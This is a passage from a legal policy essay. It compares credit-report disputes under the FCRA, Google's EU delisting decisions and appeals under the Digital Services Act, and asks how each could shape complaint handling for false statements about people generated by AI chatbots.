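Developers also have less reason to ignore complaints from private individuals than from public figures such as Starbuck and Keene. Private plaintiffs can usually win compensation for actual harm by proving negligence, and a jury could well find it negligent to leave a complaint about an invented murder unread.

A developer that does read complaints may hurt its legal defence by admitting an error. If Google did apologise to Keene and call the statements an error, its apology is now evidence against it. Lawyers may conclude that the company should have sent a stock reply like the one Holmen got from OpenAI. Courts could reduce this risk by giving weight to what a developer did after admitting the error. If it fixed the error promptly and tested the fix repeatedly, that is evidence of care, even if the statement later comes back in a new form.

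Georgia's rule on punitive damages creates a better incentive because it encourages people to ask for a correction before suing. If a prompt correction also limited the damages, the developer would have a reason to read the request. The American cases do not yet show how much a real attempt to fix the error would protect a developer, since Walters never asked for a correction, and Starbuck and Keene both allege that Google failed to make one.

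## Disputing an error in a credit report

Since 1970, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) has required American companies that sell reports about people to investigate complaints from those people. The best known are the three nationwide credit bureaus: Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. They collect data on most American adults from "furnishers", such as banks, card companies and debt collectors, and sell reports to lenders, landlords and employers. The people in the reports are in much the same position as a chatbot's non-users. They never asked a bureau to describe them, and ProPublica (2026) points out that they cannot opt out.

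The Act also covers firms that run background checks for employers. It probably doesn't cover ordinary chatbot answers, because it targets companies that assemble information about people to supply reports for decisions such as those about credit and jobs. But it specifies in unusual detail what a company must do when someone disputes a statement, and Americans have used it long enough to show where such a procedure fails.

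### What the law requires of a bureau

The steps below come from the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*.

| Step | The bureau's duty | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Conduct a "reasonable reinvestigation", free of charge | 30 days from receiving the dispute, plus up to 15 if the person sends relevant information during that time |
| Ask the furnisher | Pass on the dispute with all relevant information from the person | 5 business days |
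| Turn away a frivolous dispute | Give reasons and identify any information it still needs | 5 business days after deciding |
| Fix the file | Delete or modify whatever is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify | Promptly |
| Report the result | Send written notice and a copy of the revised report | 5 business days after finishing |
| Explain the method | On request, describe how it checked and name any furnisher it contacted | 15 days |
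| Record a disagreement | Accept a brief statement from the person and include it, or a summary, in later reports | None |
| Tell past recipients | On request, notify recipients the person names, if they got the report within the past two years (for employment) or six months (for anything else) | None |
| Restore deleted information | Do so only if the furnisher certifies it as complete and accurate, and tell the person in writing | 5 business days after restoring it |

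The most important rule is that if the bureau investigates an entry and cannot verify it, it has to delete or modify the entry, just as if it had found an error. Someone who disputes a debt therefore does not have to prove that they never owed it. Once the bureau has found an entry inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable, it can't use the extra 15 days to keep looking for support.

Congress added the 30-day limit in 1996. Before that, a bureau only had to investigate within "a reasonable period of time". A bureau that deletes the disputed entry within three business days can skip the notice to the furnisher and most of the paperwork, as long as it telephones the person promptly and confirms the deletion in writing.

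A bureau may drop a dispute as frivolous if the person hasn't supplied enough information to investigate. It must then explain what is missing, so the person can try again. Someone who loses can add a statement to their file, and the bureau may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps the person write it.

### Disputes reduced to codes

In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees the credit bureaus, sued Experian over its handling of disputes. The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025) describes in detail how the procedure works in practice. Experian denies the allegations and told ProPublica that it investigates every dispute thoroughly.

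A bureau usually contacts the furnisher through an online system called e-OSCAR. The bureau sends a one-page form with a three-digit code showing the reason for the dispute, sometimes with a short description and the person's documents. The furnisher returns the form with a two-digit code showing whether the entry is accurate or needs to change. The two companies typically exchange nothing else.

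A code can easily misrepresent a dispute. Experian's website had no option for people who had settled a debt for less than the full amount, so Experian told them to choose "Account paid in full". It then sent the furnisher a general code for disputes about an account's status. e-OSCAR has a separate code for settlements, which Experian's staff used for disputes that arrived by telephone or post. A furnisher that received only the general code might confirm the status without considering the settlement. According to the CFPB, Experian's staff also sometimes failed to attach the documents people had sent, although company policy required them to.

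The CFPB mainly alleges that Experian routinely accepted whatever the furnisher replied, even when the reply made no sense. Some furnishers reported an overdue balance larger than the total debt, or a first missed payment a month after the person had paid off the loan. In some of these cases, Experian used its own preset rules to make the figures look consistent. It didn't ask the furnisher to explain the contradiction or check inexpensive, reliable sources such as bankruptcy court records.

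Experian handles more than a million disputes a month and is under considerable pressure to process them cheaply. ProPublica reports that TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items in 2021. That is more than 220,000 items per worker, far too many for anyone to investigate each one. TransUnion has since added staff but would not say how many. Credit bureaus also have little commercial reason to challenge lenders, who supply their data and buy their reports.

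Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whom ProPublica interviewed, saw her credit score fall by about 85 points because of a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. She disputed it twice with the bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers, but did not address her documents. Her next dispute included a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she was not responsible. TransUnion answered with a postcard stating that it did not believe the dispute came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

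Even people who get an answer may not understand it. Some of Experian's letters gave the outcome as "Processed" and explained that the item "was either updated or deleted". Others announced an update but showed identical before-and-after snapshots of the account.

The case against Experian is still open. In August 2025 the CFPB filed a second amended complaint with largely the same allegations, and in October the court refused to dismiss it. The last event listed on the CFPB's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* page is a procedural ruling of 26 January 2026, when both sides were still gathering evidence. But the agency has dropped six other cases under the same Act, according to *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a review by the law firm Goodwin.

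### How often disputes lead to a correction

The best-known measurement of credit report errors dates back to 2012, when the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reported on 1,001 people who had reviewed their credit reports with expert help. About 26% found at least one error that might affect their credit score. After they filed disputes, 21% of all participants got a change to at least one report, and 13% saw their score change. For about 5%, the correction was large enough that lenders might have offered them better terms.

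These results suggest that well-prepared people could get many errors corrected. But a change to a report does not prove that the entry was wrong, because a bureau also has to delete a true entry that it can't verify. In 2015 the Commission followed up with 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 84 still believed that at least some of the disputed information was wrong, and half of that group planned to give up.

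More recent figures come from complaints to the CFPB, which forwards them to the companies for a response. These complaints cover only some disputes, because most people dispute an entry with the bureau itself, and the bureaus don't publish how those disputes end. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025, of which 5.1 million concerned the three big bureaus. In 2019 the agency received about 352,000 complaints on all subjects combined. Companies closed 40% of the 2025 reporting complaints with non-monetary relief, which usually means a change to the report, and 51% with only an explanation. They gave most of the rest an administrative response, for example because they suspected fraud or an unauthorised sender.

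The average combines very different rates at the bureaus. ProPublica found that Experian granted relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and in less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax's rate showed no similar decline. In January 2025, Equifax had agreed to a $15 million settlement with the CFPB and committed to reform its dispute process under continuing oversight. ProPublica links the declines at Experian and TransUnion to the Trump administration's cuts to the CFPB.

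The timing fits that explanation, but the numbers are less reliable than they look. In a 2026 statement, the CFPB admitted that companies had used different definitions of relief. It also reported that the number of complaints the three bureaus closed with relief rose from 1.3 million in 2024 to 2.1 million in 2025. Experian had also begun to give more administrative responses, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in Experian's relief rate came from correcting fewer reports and how much from classifying its replies differently. An AI developer that published the share of complaints it had "resolved" would create the same confusion unless it defined the word. Preferably, a complaint would count as resolved only if the statement no longer appeared when the developer tested for it.

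#### Mass complaints and missing records

Some of the complaints are not genuine. Credit repair companies charge people to challenge negative entries on their reports, including accurate ones. The CFPB attributes much of the growth in complaints to these companies, social media advice and AI tools. The rule on unverifiable information makes this tactic attractive, because a true entry is removed if the furnisher doesn't answer in time. Chatbot developers could have the same problem, since software that writes a plausible complaint in seconds could send them thousands on behalf of people who want true statements removed.

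The CFPB and a congressional subcommittee found that the bureaus' methods for spotting third parties were too broad and led them to dismiss legitimate complaints. Sheppard's postcard may have been one of these. A developer that doubts a complainant's identity should say what would settle the doubt, as the FCRA already requires when a bureau rejects a dispute for lack of information.

Since February 2026, the CFPB has told people to dispute an error with the bureau before they complain to the agency. According to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*, they may have to wait up to 45 days for the bureau to finish handling the dispute, and must attest that they filed it. This order is reasonable in principle, but complainants and bureaus often disagree about whether a dispute took place. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025),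 which covers January 2024 to June 2025, around 90% of complainants reported an earlier dispute, but Equifax confirmed one in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. A dated receipt with a reference number would prevent many of these disagreements, and would also help a non-user who later needs to show that a developer had been notified.

Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the agency will stop publishing complaints in people's own words. The public will then find it harder to notice patterns in the complaints.

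### One false conviction in both systems

Suppose Daniel Weber applies for a job, and the employer orders a background check. The report lists a fraud conviction that belongs to another Daniel Weber. The employer also asks a chatbot about the applicant, and it answers that he was convicted of fraud.

Weber will probably find out about the first error, because the FCRA requires an employer that intends to reject him because of the report to give him a copy beforehand. No similar rule applies when an employer asks a chatbot about him, so he might never learn why he didn't get the job. The rest of the comparison assumes the employer tells him.

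#### Checking the conviction

The background check firm has to forward Weber's dispute to whoever supplied the conviction record, such as a company that collects court records. If it does nothing more, the error could easily remain, because the supplier might find that a Daniel Weber was convicted of fraud and confirm the entry. The firm also needs to check whether the conviction belongs to this Daniel Weber, which it can do by comparing his date of birth with the one in the court file.

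If the chatbot merged the two men, its developer can make the same mistake. A reviewer who searches for "Daniel Weber fraud" will find articles about a real conviction and may reject the complaint. If the chatbot invented the conviction, the developer has no supplier to ask. It therefore lacks the bureaus' easiest excuse for not investigating and has to look for support itself.

When the claim comes from a web page, the publisher is the closest equivalent to a furnisher. The developer could ask the publisher for evidence, but the publisher has no duty to answer. Furnishers are legally required to investigate disputes that bureaus forward to them, yet the Experian allegations suggest that many of their answers are still unreliable. A publisher's confirmation without evidence should therefore not be enough to keep a damaging claim.

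#### Deciding when nobody can verify it

If the background check firm can't verify the conviction, it has to delete or modify the entry. This rule would suit invented statements well. OpenAI's inability to investigate disputed facts now counts against the person complaining, but under this rule it would be a reason to remove the conviction. Weber would have to identify the claim and dispute it, but he wouldn't have to prove that he had never committed fraud. The Munich court assigned the burden in much the same way for seriously damaging claims.

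The rule needs some adjustment for people in public life. If Weber were a mayor and a newspaper reported from unnamed sources that prosecutors were investigating him, the developer could not confirm the investigation. But deleting every mention of it would let politicians suppress serious journalism by disputing it. A credit report goes to a few businesses and mostly concerns private finances, so less is lost when a bureau deletes a true entry by mistake.

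For a chatbot, a more sensible rule would require a reliable source that is about the right person and supports the claim as worded. The newspaper article would then support a statement that the paper had reported an investigation, but not that Weber was a fraudster. This rule would also offer some protection against abuse. A man with a real conviction could dispute a statement about it, but a court record or a solid news report would usually be enough to keep the statement. He would succeed mainly if the developer did not look for evidence or the evidence was no longer available.

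The right to add a statement is useful when the facts remain in dispute. The chatbot could mention that the mayor denies wrongdoing, but this would be a poor remedy for an invented conviction, because every reader would still see the accusation, and the denial might make it seem more credible.

#### Telling Weber and the employer

The background check firm has to send Weber a copy of the revised report. A chatbot has no file on him, but its developer could ask it about him again and send him the questions, the answers and the date. That would be more informative than Experian's "Processed", though it would cover only the questions the developer thought to ask.

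Weber can also have the firm notify the employer of the deletion. That may come too late for this job, but it could clear his name there. The chatbot's developer can notify the people who received its answer only if it kept a record of the answer and can still connect it to them. Under the FCRA, the consumer is expected to name the recipients, but Weber can't do that here because he doesn't know who else asked the chatbot about him. The developer would have to search its logs for the accusation and send those users a correction, without telling Weber who they were.

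Searching users' conversations intrudes on their privacy, but it seems justified for a false report of a conviction if the developer already holds the logs. Keeping everyone's conversations for two years in case somebody complains would be much harder to justify. If the developer has no logs, it should tell Weber that it can't reach earlier readers, so that he knows to contact the employer himself.

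#### Keeping the conviction out

After deleting the entry, the background check firm must have reasonable procedures to keep it from reappearing. The CFPB alleges that Experian stopped a furnisher from sending a deleted debt again, but did not stop a different furnisher from reporting the same debt. If the original lender sold the debt, the buyer could report it under its own name, and the entry would reappear without the certification or written notice that the law requires. Experian could have compared the original creditor, the balance and the date of the first missed payment, but according to the CFPB it had no procedures for doing so.

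A false claim that someone was convicted of a crime can reappear in a chatbot's answers in much the same way. If the developer excludes one web page, the system may still read a copy on another site. The claim can also reappear in different words, so the developer needs to record the substance of the accusation and check for that, as Experian could have checked for the underlying debt.

A new version of the model may also produce the false conviction again without any new source. The closest equivalent to the rule on restored information is to repeat the tests after each model update. Nobody can certify a conviction that never happened, so the developer should keep the claim out unless it finds a reliable source. If the claim returns, the developer should tell Weber within days, as a bureau would have to. Otherwise he has to keep asking the chatbot about himself or wait for another employer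 to tell him.

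## Asking a search engine to delist a result

An employer who reads something worrying about Daniel Weber in a chatbot's answer will probably also search for his name on Google. Since 2014, people in Europe have been able to ask a search engine to stop showing a particular page in the results for their name, which lawyers call delisting. Like non-users who complain about a chatbot, they object to what the system shows other people about them. Google alone receives well over 100,000 such requests a year, and its own staff decide them.

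### The auction notices in *La Vanguardia*

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices naming Mario Costeja González in connection with a property auction to recover social security debts. Twelve years later a Google search for his name still led to them, although the debt proceedings had ended long before. He complained to Spain's data protection authority about the newspaper and Google. The authority rejected the complaint against the newspaper, because a ministry had ordered the notices' publication to attract bidders, but upheld the one against Google.

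Google challenged that decision, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). Its judgment in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014) made search engines responsible for what they show about a person, separately from the publishers of the pages. The court reasoned that a search for someone's name gives any internet user a "structured overview" of that person's life, built from pages that would otherwise be very hard to connect. That overview can intrude on privacy more than the original page does.

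A person can therefore go straight to the search engine, even if the publisher can lawfully keep the page online. Even true information can qualify for delisting if it has become inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, for example because so much time has passed. The person doesn't have to show that the link harms them. Privacy normally outweighs both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page by searching for the name, but this can change if the person has a role in public life. The court saw no reason for such an exception in Costeja González's case, though it left the final assessment to the Spanish judges.

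Delisting removes a link only from the results for the person's name. The page stays on the publisher's website and can still appear in searches for other words.

### From the web form to a decision

Google has accepted delisting requests through a web form since 29 May 2014. According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, part of its transparency report, staff review each request and may ask for more information. They email the person their decision, with a brief explanation if they refuse. Someone who disagrees can go to a data protection authority or a court.

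Google's reviewers consider whether a page concerns the person's professional life, a past crime, political office or another public position. They also consider whether the person wrote the content and whether it is journalism or a government document. In its anonymised examples, Google delisted 12 pages about banned nationalist lyrics on the invitation to an Austrian fraternity event, because the person had been a student at the time and was not politically active. It kept 11 pages about a Bulgarian politician's allegedly illegal professional practice. It also kept four articles about someone sentenced to seven years for rape and sexual abuse, but delisted a 2003 article about a Croatian family's living conditions.

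In these examples, Google mainly had to decide whether the public still needed the information, not whether it was true. The factors OpenAI uses to assess removal requests closely resemble Google's, which may be why they work better for old convictions than for invented ones.

In October 2026 a Milan court ordered Google to change how it handles delisting requests, granting an injunction that members of Algopolio, a digital rights association, had sought on behalf of a wider group. Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process* reports that the court considered Google's replies too standardised and automated to comply with the GDPR. The court gave Google until 15 November to let people send supporting documents and to explain refusals in terms they can understand, according to Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio, il Tribunale di Milano ordina a Google di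 modificare le* (2026). Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026) reports that Google disagreed and said it would appeal.

An AI developer could easily adopt both requirements from the start. People who get a standard refusal have to guess why their request failed or go to a regulator, but if they know the reason, they can supply the missing evidence.

### Who asks, and how often Google agrees

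The newest figures cover only Poland. Polskie Radio (2026) reports that Poles submitted nearly 24,200 delisting requests in 2025, up from about 13,800 the year before, and that most concerned links to false content. If this is typical, many people already use delisting to contest false information, which is also the problem non-users have with chatbots.

Google's report for Europe as a whole runs to February 2025. By then, Google had received 1,728,375 requests to delist 6,809,234 links. It had delisted 51.3% of the links it had finished reviewing. That percentage excludes about 900,000 links that were still under review or for which Google needed more information. Annual requests rose from about 119,000 in 2019 to about 177,000 in 2024.

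Private individuals made 90.7% of the requests since January 2016, and politicians and government officials made less than 2%. A few people ask for a great deal, since Google attributes about 1.4 million links to 1% of requesters. The sites from which it has delisted the most links include the following:

| Site | Links people asked Google to delist | Share delisted |
|---|---|---|
| annuaire.118712.fr, a French telephone directory | 49,537 | 86% |
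| mrkoll.se, a Swedish people-search site | 77,213 | 75% |
| ratsit.se, another Swedish people-search site | 30,069 | 73% |
| twitter.com | 79,806 | 46% |
| www.facebook.com | 119,319 | 42% |
| www.youtube.com | 67,394 | 34% |

A private person's directory entry is an easy case because the public rarely needs it. Social media posts are harder because Google may refuse if the person wrote the post or has another solution, such as deleting it.

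Early figures show a similar group of requesters. Fortune (2015) reported that the *Guardian* had found data on more than 220,000 requests in the source code of old versions of Google's report. Over 95% came from ordinary people rather than criminals, politicians or other public figures. The approval rate has varied more. Google removed more than half of the links in the first months, but by 2015 it was refusing 59%, according to ITPro's *Google refuses to touch 59% of "right to be forgotten" links*. Fortune (2018) reported an overall approval rate of 43.4% in early 2018. That rate has since risen to 51.3%, so Google must have approved more than half of the links it reviewed after early 2018. Its figures don't show whether it became more generous or received easier requests.

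In the five years to late May 2019, Google received about 809,000 delisting requests concerning 3.1 million links. Binns and Edwards compared unlearning with 3 million "requests", but that is probably the number of links. Far fewer people asked for delisting than their comparison suggests, so fewer people may also want a model to forget them.

### When the person says the page is false

Costeja González did not dispute the notices, but the CJEU dealt with disputed facts in *TU, RE v Google LLC* (C-460/20, 2022). TU ran a group of investment companies, and RE was his partner. In 2015 a website published three articles criticising the group's investment model, one with photographs of TU in a luxury car and a helicopter. TU and RE said the articles contained false claims and that the site's operator had blackmailed them. Others had accused the operator of publishing negative reports and then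 offering to delete them for money. Google refused to delist the articles, arguing that it did not know whether they were inaccurate.

Two courts in Cologne sided with Google. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the CJEU whether people should first have to sue the publisher, where they reasonably can, to get at least a provisional ruling on the facts. The CJEU considered that too heavy a burden. The person must show that the page is manifestly inaccurate, but need only provide evidence they can reasonably be expected to find.

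| What the search engine learns from the person | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Evidence that a significant part of the page is obviously false | Delist the link |
| A court decision against the publisher that finds a significant part false, at least provisionally | Delist the link |
| Evidence that leaves the matter unclear, and no court decision | Nothing, though the person can go to a regulator or court |
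| Proof that only a minor detail is wrong | Nothing, because hiding the whole page would be disproportionate |
| Proceedings over the page's accuracy are under way | Add a warning about them to the search results |

If a significant part of the page is false, freedom of information is no longer a reason to keep the result listed, because that freedom does not include a right to spread false information. The court distinguished factual claims from opinions, which nobody can prove true or false.

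The search engine does not have to look for facts that the person has not supplied, or organise a debate between the person and the publisher. The CJEU feared that search engines would otherwise delist almost everything people complained about to avoid the cost of investigating. Its Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had wanted Google to do more. According to SCL's *Advocate General opinion on de-referencing*, he thought the person should provide initial evidence and the search engine should then check whether the request was justified.

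A search engine that cannot tell whether an article is true may keep the link, whereas an American credit bureau that cannot verify a disputed debt has to delete or modify the entry. OpenAI's procedure is closer to the search engine's, since OpenAI asks people for evidence and says it cannot investigate disputed facts.

The search rule, which expects the subject to bring evidence, makes sense when somebody else published the claim. Google did not write the articles about TU and has no relationship with the website, and a wrong decision to delist would hide other people's writing. These reasons don't apply to a murder that a model invented. An AI answer that accurately summarises a newspaper investigation is much closer to a search result, so it is fairer to expect evidence from the subject in that case.

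The exception for minor errors also depends on the fact that a search engine can only show or hide a link. If it delisted an article over one wrong date, readers would lose the whole article. An AI developer can often remove or correct a single sentence and keep the rest of the answer, so it has less excuse for leaving a small error alone.

### Where the link disappears, and who finds out

When Google grants a request, it removes the link from all its European search results. It also uses the searcher's location to hide the link from anyone in the requester's own country. If a woman in France succeeds, someone searching her name in Paris should not find the page on any version of Google, but an employer in New York still can.

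France's data protection authority wanted Google to delist results worldwide. In 2019 the CJEU held that EU law does not require this but does not prohibit a national authority or court from ordering it after weighing the rights at stake. If Google delists a result only in Europe, employers and acquaintances elsewhere can still find it. But countries disagree about how much privacy should limit speech, and if Europe could decide what Americans find, other governments could demand the same power over what Europeans find.

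That argument is strong for a true article about an old debt but much weaker for an invented crime, because no country's public benefits from reading about a crime that never happened. A developer that confirms such an error should fix it everywhere, particularly if it offers the same model in every country.

Google has also argued with regulators over whether to tell publishers when it delists their pages. A publisher that knows about a removal can point out a mistake, such as granting the request of a politician who posed as a private person. But it may work out who made the request and write about it, which would draw attention to the information the person wanted to hide. European data protection authorities objected to routine notices in 2014, and in 2020 Sweden's authority fined Google in a delisting case and ordered it to stop sending them. A sensible compromise would be to contact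 the publisher only when the reviewer needs its help with a difficult case. The dispute would hardly arise over a statement that a chatbot invented, but it could if a developer stopped the chatbot from reading a particular newspaper article.

### A name without a web address

A delisting decision applies to a combination of a person's name and a web address. The reviewer can open the page the person complained about. Once Google has blocked that combination, the person can search for their name and check whether the link has gone. All other pages about them stay in the results.

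A generated statement about Holmen includes his name but has no web address. If OpenAI acted on the name alone, it would hide everything about him, which is the remedy Schrems rejected. To be as precise as a search engine, OpenAI would have to block the combination of his name and the accusation that he murdered his children, and an accusation is harder to recognise than a web address. When an answer relies on a web page, the developer also has that page's address and can stop using the page for questions about that person.

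The reasoning in the Google Spain judgment applies to chatbots more easily than delisting does. The CJEU was concerned that a list of links lets strangers build a profile of someone. A chatbot that answers "Who is Daniel Weber?" writes the profile itself. A careful employer reading search results might notice that one page describes a teacher in Bremen and another a convicted fraudster in Vienna, but would lose that clue if a chatbot merged the two into one profile.

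Delisting would not help Weber with the original article either. The article is accurate and concerns another man, so he cannot show that it is false.

#### Whether delisted pages still reach AI answers

Someone who has had a page delisted may expect chatbots to stop repeating it too. Van Lynden (2026) wrote two articles on delisting and AI assistants for Everything-PR, a public relations trade site. *Right to Be Forgotten* describes delisting as now affecting AI assistants, and *AI Right to Be Forgotten* describes asking OpenAI, Google and others to stop repeating delisted stories. There seem to be no published measurements of how often delisted pages still contribute to chatbots' answers about the person who had them delisted.

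AI systems probably do sometimes use pages that Google has delisted. The page remains online, so a developer's own software can still collect it for training or read it when a user asks a question. Google's decision would not affect a chatbot that uses a different search engine. The delisting also covers only searches for the person's name, so a chatbot that relied on Google might still find the page by searching for "1998 property auction Barcelona". But a system that searched for the name and read only the top European results would probably miss it.

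People who have had links delisted could help test whether chatbots still use those pages. They could ask several chatbots about themselves, with web search on and off, and record whether the answers cite the pages or repeat their contents. Until somebody does this on a reasonable scale, it is safer to send the chatbot's developer a separate request.

### Private companies as judges

Critics of the Google Spain judgment object that it lets a private company decide what the public may find. Google's reviewers weigh two fundamental rights against each other, usually in private and without hearing from the publisher. A company could save money by approving every request, since the person who asked would be satisfied and few others would notice. Google evidently does not do this, since it refuses almost half of the links, but the refusal rate does not show whether it refuses the right ones.

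The Advocate General in C-460/20 replied that lawmakers have since written this role into Article 17 of the GDPR, which makes the right to erasure subject to freedom of expression and information. That answers the complaint that judges invented the arrangement, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is a good one. A stronger reply is that courts could not hear 177,000 cases a year from people who mostly want to hide things like an old address, so most people would get no remedy if every request had to begin in court. The CJEU considers courts best placed to strike a difficult balance, so it makes sense for them to review the hard cases after the company has dealt with the easy ones.

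The objection has little force against removing a claim that a model invented, because nobody loses access to anything a person wrote. It matters more when a developer stops its chatbot from reporting what a newspaper found. The public can still read the article, but people who get their news from AI answers are less likely to. The person who asked for a removal can challenge a refusal before a regulator or a court. Neither of the two CJEU judgments gives the publisher a similar way to challenge a removal, and a publisher that isn't notified may never learn of one.

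## Appealing a platform's decision under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives a right of appeal both to the person who posted something on social media and to the person who complained about it. By contrast, when Google delists a page, the publisher may never find out or get a chance to appeal. The DSA defines illegal content to include anything that breaks EU law or a member state's law, so a defamatory post can qualify.

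### From a report to an independent body

Suppose a Facebook post calls Daniel Weber, who has no Facebook account, a convicted fraudster. The table shows the four steps in the adopted text of the Act, published by the Council of the EU.

| Step | Who can use it | Time limit | Cost to the person | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report illegal content (Article 16) | Anyone | A "timely" decision, with no number of days | No fee mentioned | The company decides |
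| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | The user whose content or account the company restricts | By the day the restriction starts | None | Explains the decision and how to challenge it |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | That user, or whoever reported the content | At least six months to complain; an answer "without undue delay" | Free | The company must reverse a decision that proves unfounded |
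| Independent dispute body (Article 21) | The same people | 90 days, or up to 180 for highly complex disputes | Free or a nominal fee | Not binding |

Articles 16 and 17 apply to hosting services, which store information that users provide. Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread this information to the public. Most small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

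Weber's report has to explain why the post is illegal and give its exact web address. If a diligent company could recognise the illegality from the report "without a detailed legal examination", the report counts as knowledge of the illegal content, and Facebook can lose its protection from liability if it leaves the post up. Weber's denial alone might not be enough, but a court file showing the other Daniel Weber's date of birth probably would be. Under the Act, a company does not lose its protection merely by looking for illegal content in good faith, which addresses one of the worries in the Zeran case.

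If Facebook removes the post, it tells the post's author which facts and rule it relied on and whether it used automation. If Facebook leaves the post up, Article 16 entitles Weber only to the decision and information about how to challenge it. He gets a reasoned answer only after he files an internal complaint, so he may have to write that complaint without knowing why Facebook rejected his report.

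The rights to complain and to use a dispute body belong to "recipients of the service". This normally means users, but both articles expressly include people who have submitted a report, so Weber should not need an account. Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission, in *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act*, likewise tells people they can turn to such a body if a platform has not dealt with their report of illegal content.

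The platform may not leave decisions on internal complaints entirely to software, and qualified staff must supervise those decisions. Weber can also go to a dispute body that a national regulator has certified. If he wins there, the platform pays the body's fees and his reasonable expenses. If he loses, he owes the platform nothing unless he clearly acted in bad faith. The platform must cooperate with the body in good faith but can reject the outcome. Weber can go to court at any stage.

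### How the appeals turn out

Users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These figures cover people whose own posts or accounts a platform had restricted, so they offer little evidence about complaints like Weber's. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, rather than to remove content reported as illegal.

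Far fewer disputes reach the independent bodies. These bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The numbers have since grown. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes at that body alone between April 2025 and March 2026, about 12,400 of them eligible. The centre took 65 days on average to decide a case.

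| What the person wanted | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get an account back | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Get their own content back | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Have someone else's content removed | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content and can issue a default decision for the user if the platform sends nothing within 30 days. It issued 7,378 default decisions, 72% of all its decisions. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes claimed they could not find the content, or sent only the user's profile text. In 2025 YouTube objected that the Centre lacked privacy safeguards for sharing user data, as The Sun (Malaysia) reported in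 *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The two have since agreed on how to share data, and YouTube has begun sending content.

Complaints about posts that are still online fare better, partly because the Centre can open the link itself. A false chatbot answer usually has no link, so a body reviewing the answer would depend much more on the developer.

Platforms often take no action after losing a dispute. The Centre reviewed content that platforms had left up, mostly hate speech, in more than 1,000 disputes brought by three civil society groups. It sided with the groups in 68% of these disputes, but knows of only a handful in which the platform then acted. In the rest, the platforms rejected the decision or did not respond. The Centre has no consistent data on compliance in other disputes.

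The Centre would probably not be the right body for Weber, because it judges whether a platform followed its own policies and does not take disputes about illegal content. He would need another body with expertise in defamation. In the closest category in the Centre's figures, harassment and bullying, it overturned 29 of 79 decisions (37%) to leave a reported post up.

#### What a reversal rate measures

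The share of appealed decisions that a platform reverses can be much higher than the share of all its decisions that are wrong. Suppose a platform makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. If half of the people it wronged appeal, along with 5% of everyone else, it receives 250 justified appeals and 475 unjustified ones. A reviewer who made no mistakes would reverse 34% of the appealed decisions, although only 5% of all decisions were wrong. The reversal rate could also understate the error rate, for example if many wronged people never appeal or if reviewers simply confirm what their colleagues decided.

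The overturn rate also depends on the mix of cases. Hate speech made up about two-thirds of the Centre's reviewed decisions on content left online. Without those cases, the share overturned falls from 63% to just under half. Specialist groups that choose their cases carefully can also raise the rate, so ranking platforms by such figures is risky.

The share of decisions against platforms can be even more misleading when it includes default decisions, which the Centre makes when a platform sends no content. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* says "over three-quarters" of the decisions in the Centre's first report went against the platform, including defaults. Counted that way, the newer figure would be 88%, instead of the 59% the Centre found when it could see the content.

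Reversals do show that a second review changes many outcomes. An AI developer could better estimate how often its reviewers make mistakes by rechecking a random sample of refused complaints, including those that nobody appealed. The sample would still miss people who never complained.

### Two faster procedures

Section 5 of the UK's Defamation Act 2013 lets a website operator avoid liability for a user's post by passing the complaint to the post's author. The operator has 48 hours to do so, and the author then has five days to reply. If the author does not reply or agrees to removal, the operator must take the post down within another 48 hours. If the author objects and supplies a name and postal address, the post can stay up. The operator gives those details to the complainant only if the author consents. Otherwise, the complainant may have to ask a court for them. The complainant does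 not need to be a user of the site.

This spares the operator from deciding who is right, but it needs an author who can defend the statement. When a model invents a criminal conviction, nobody can do that. The developer would also struggle to use the defence, because it has to show that it did not post the statement itself. Still, the rule on silence would suit chatbots, as would the American rule that credit bureaus must delete or modify what they cannot verify, and for the same reason.

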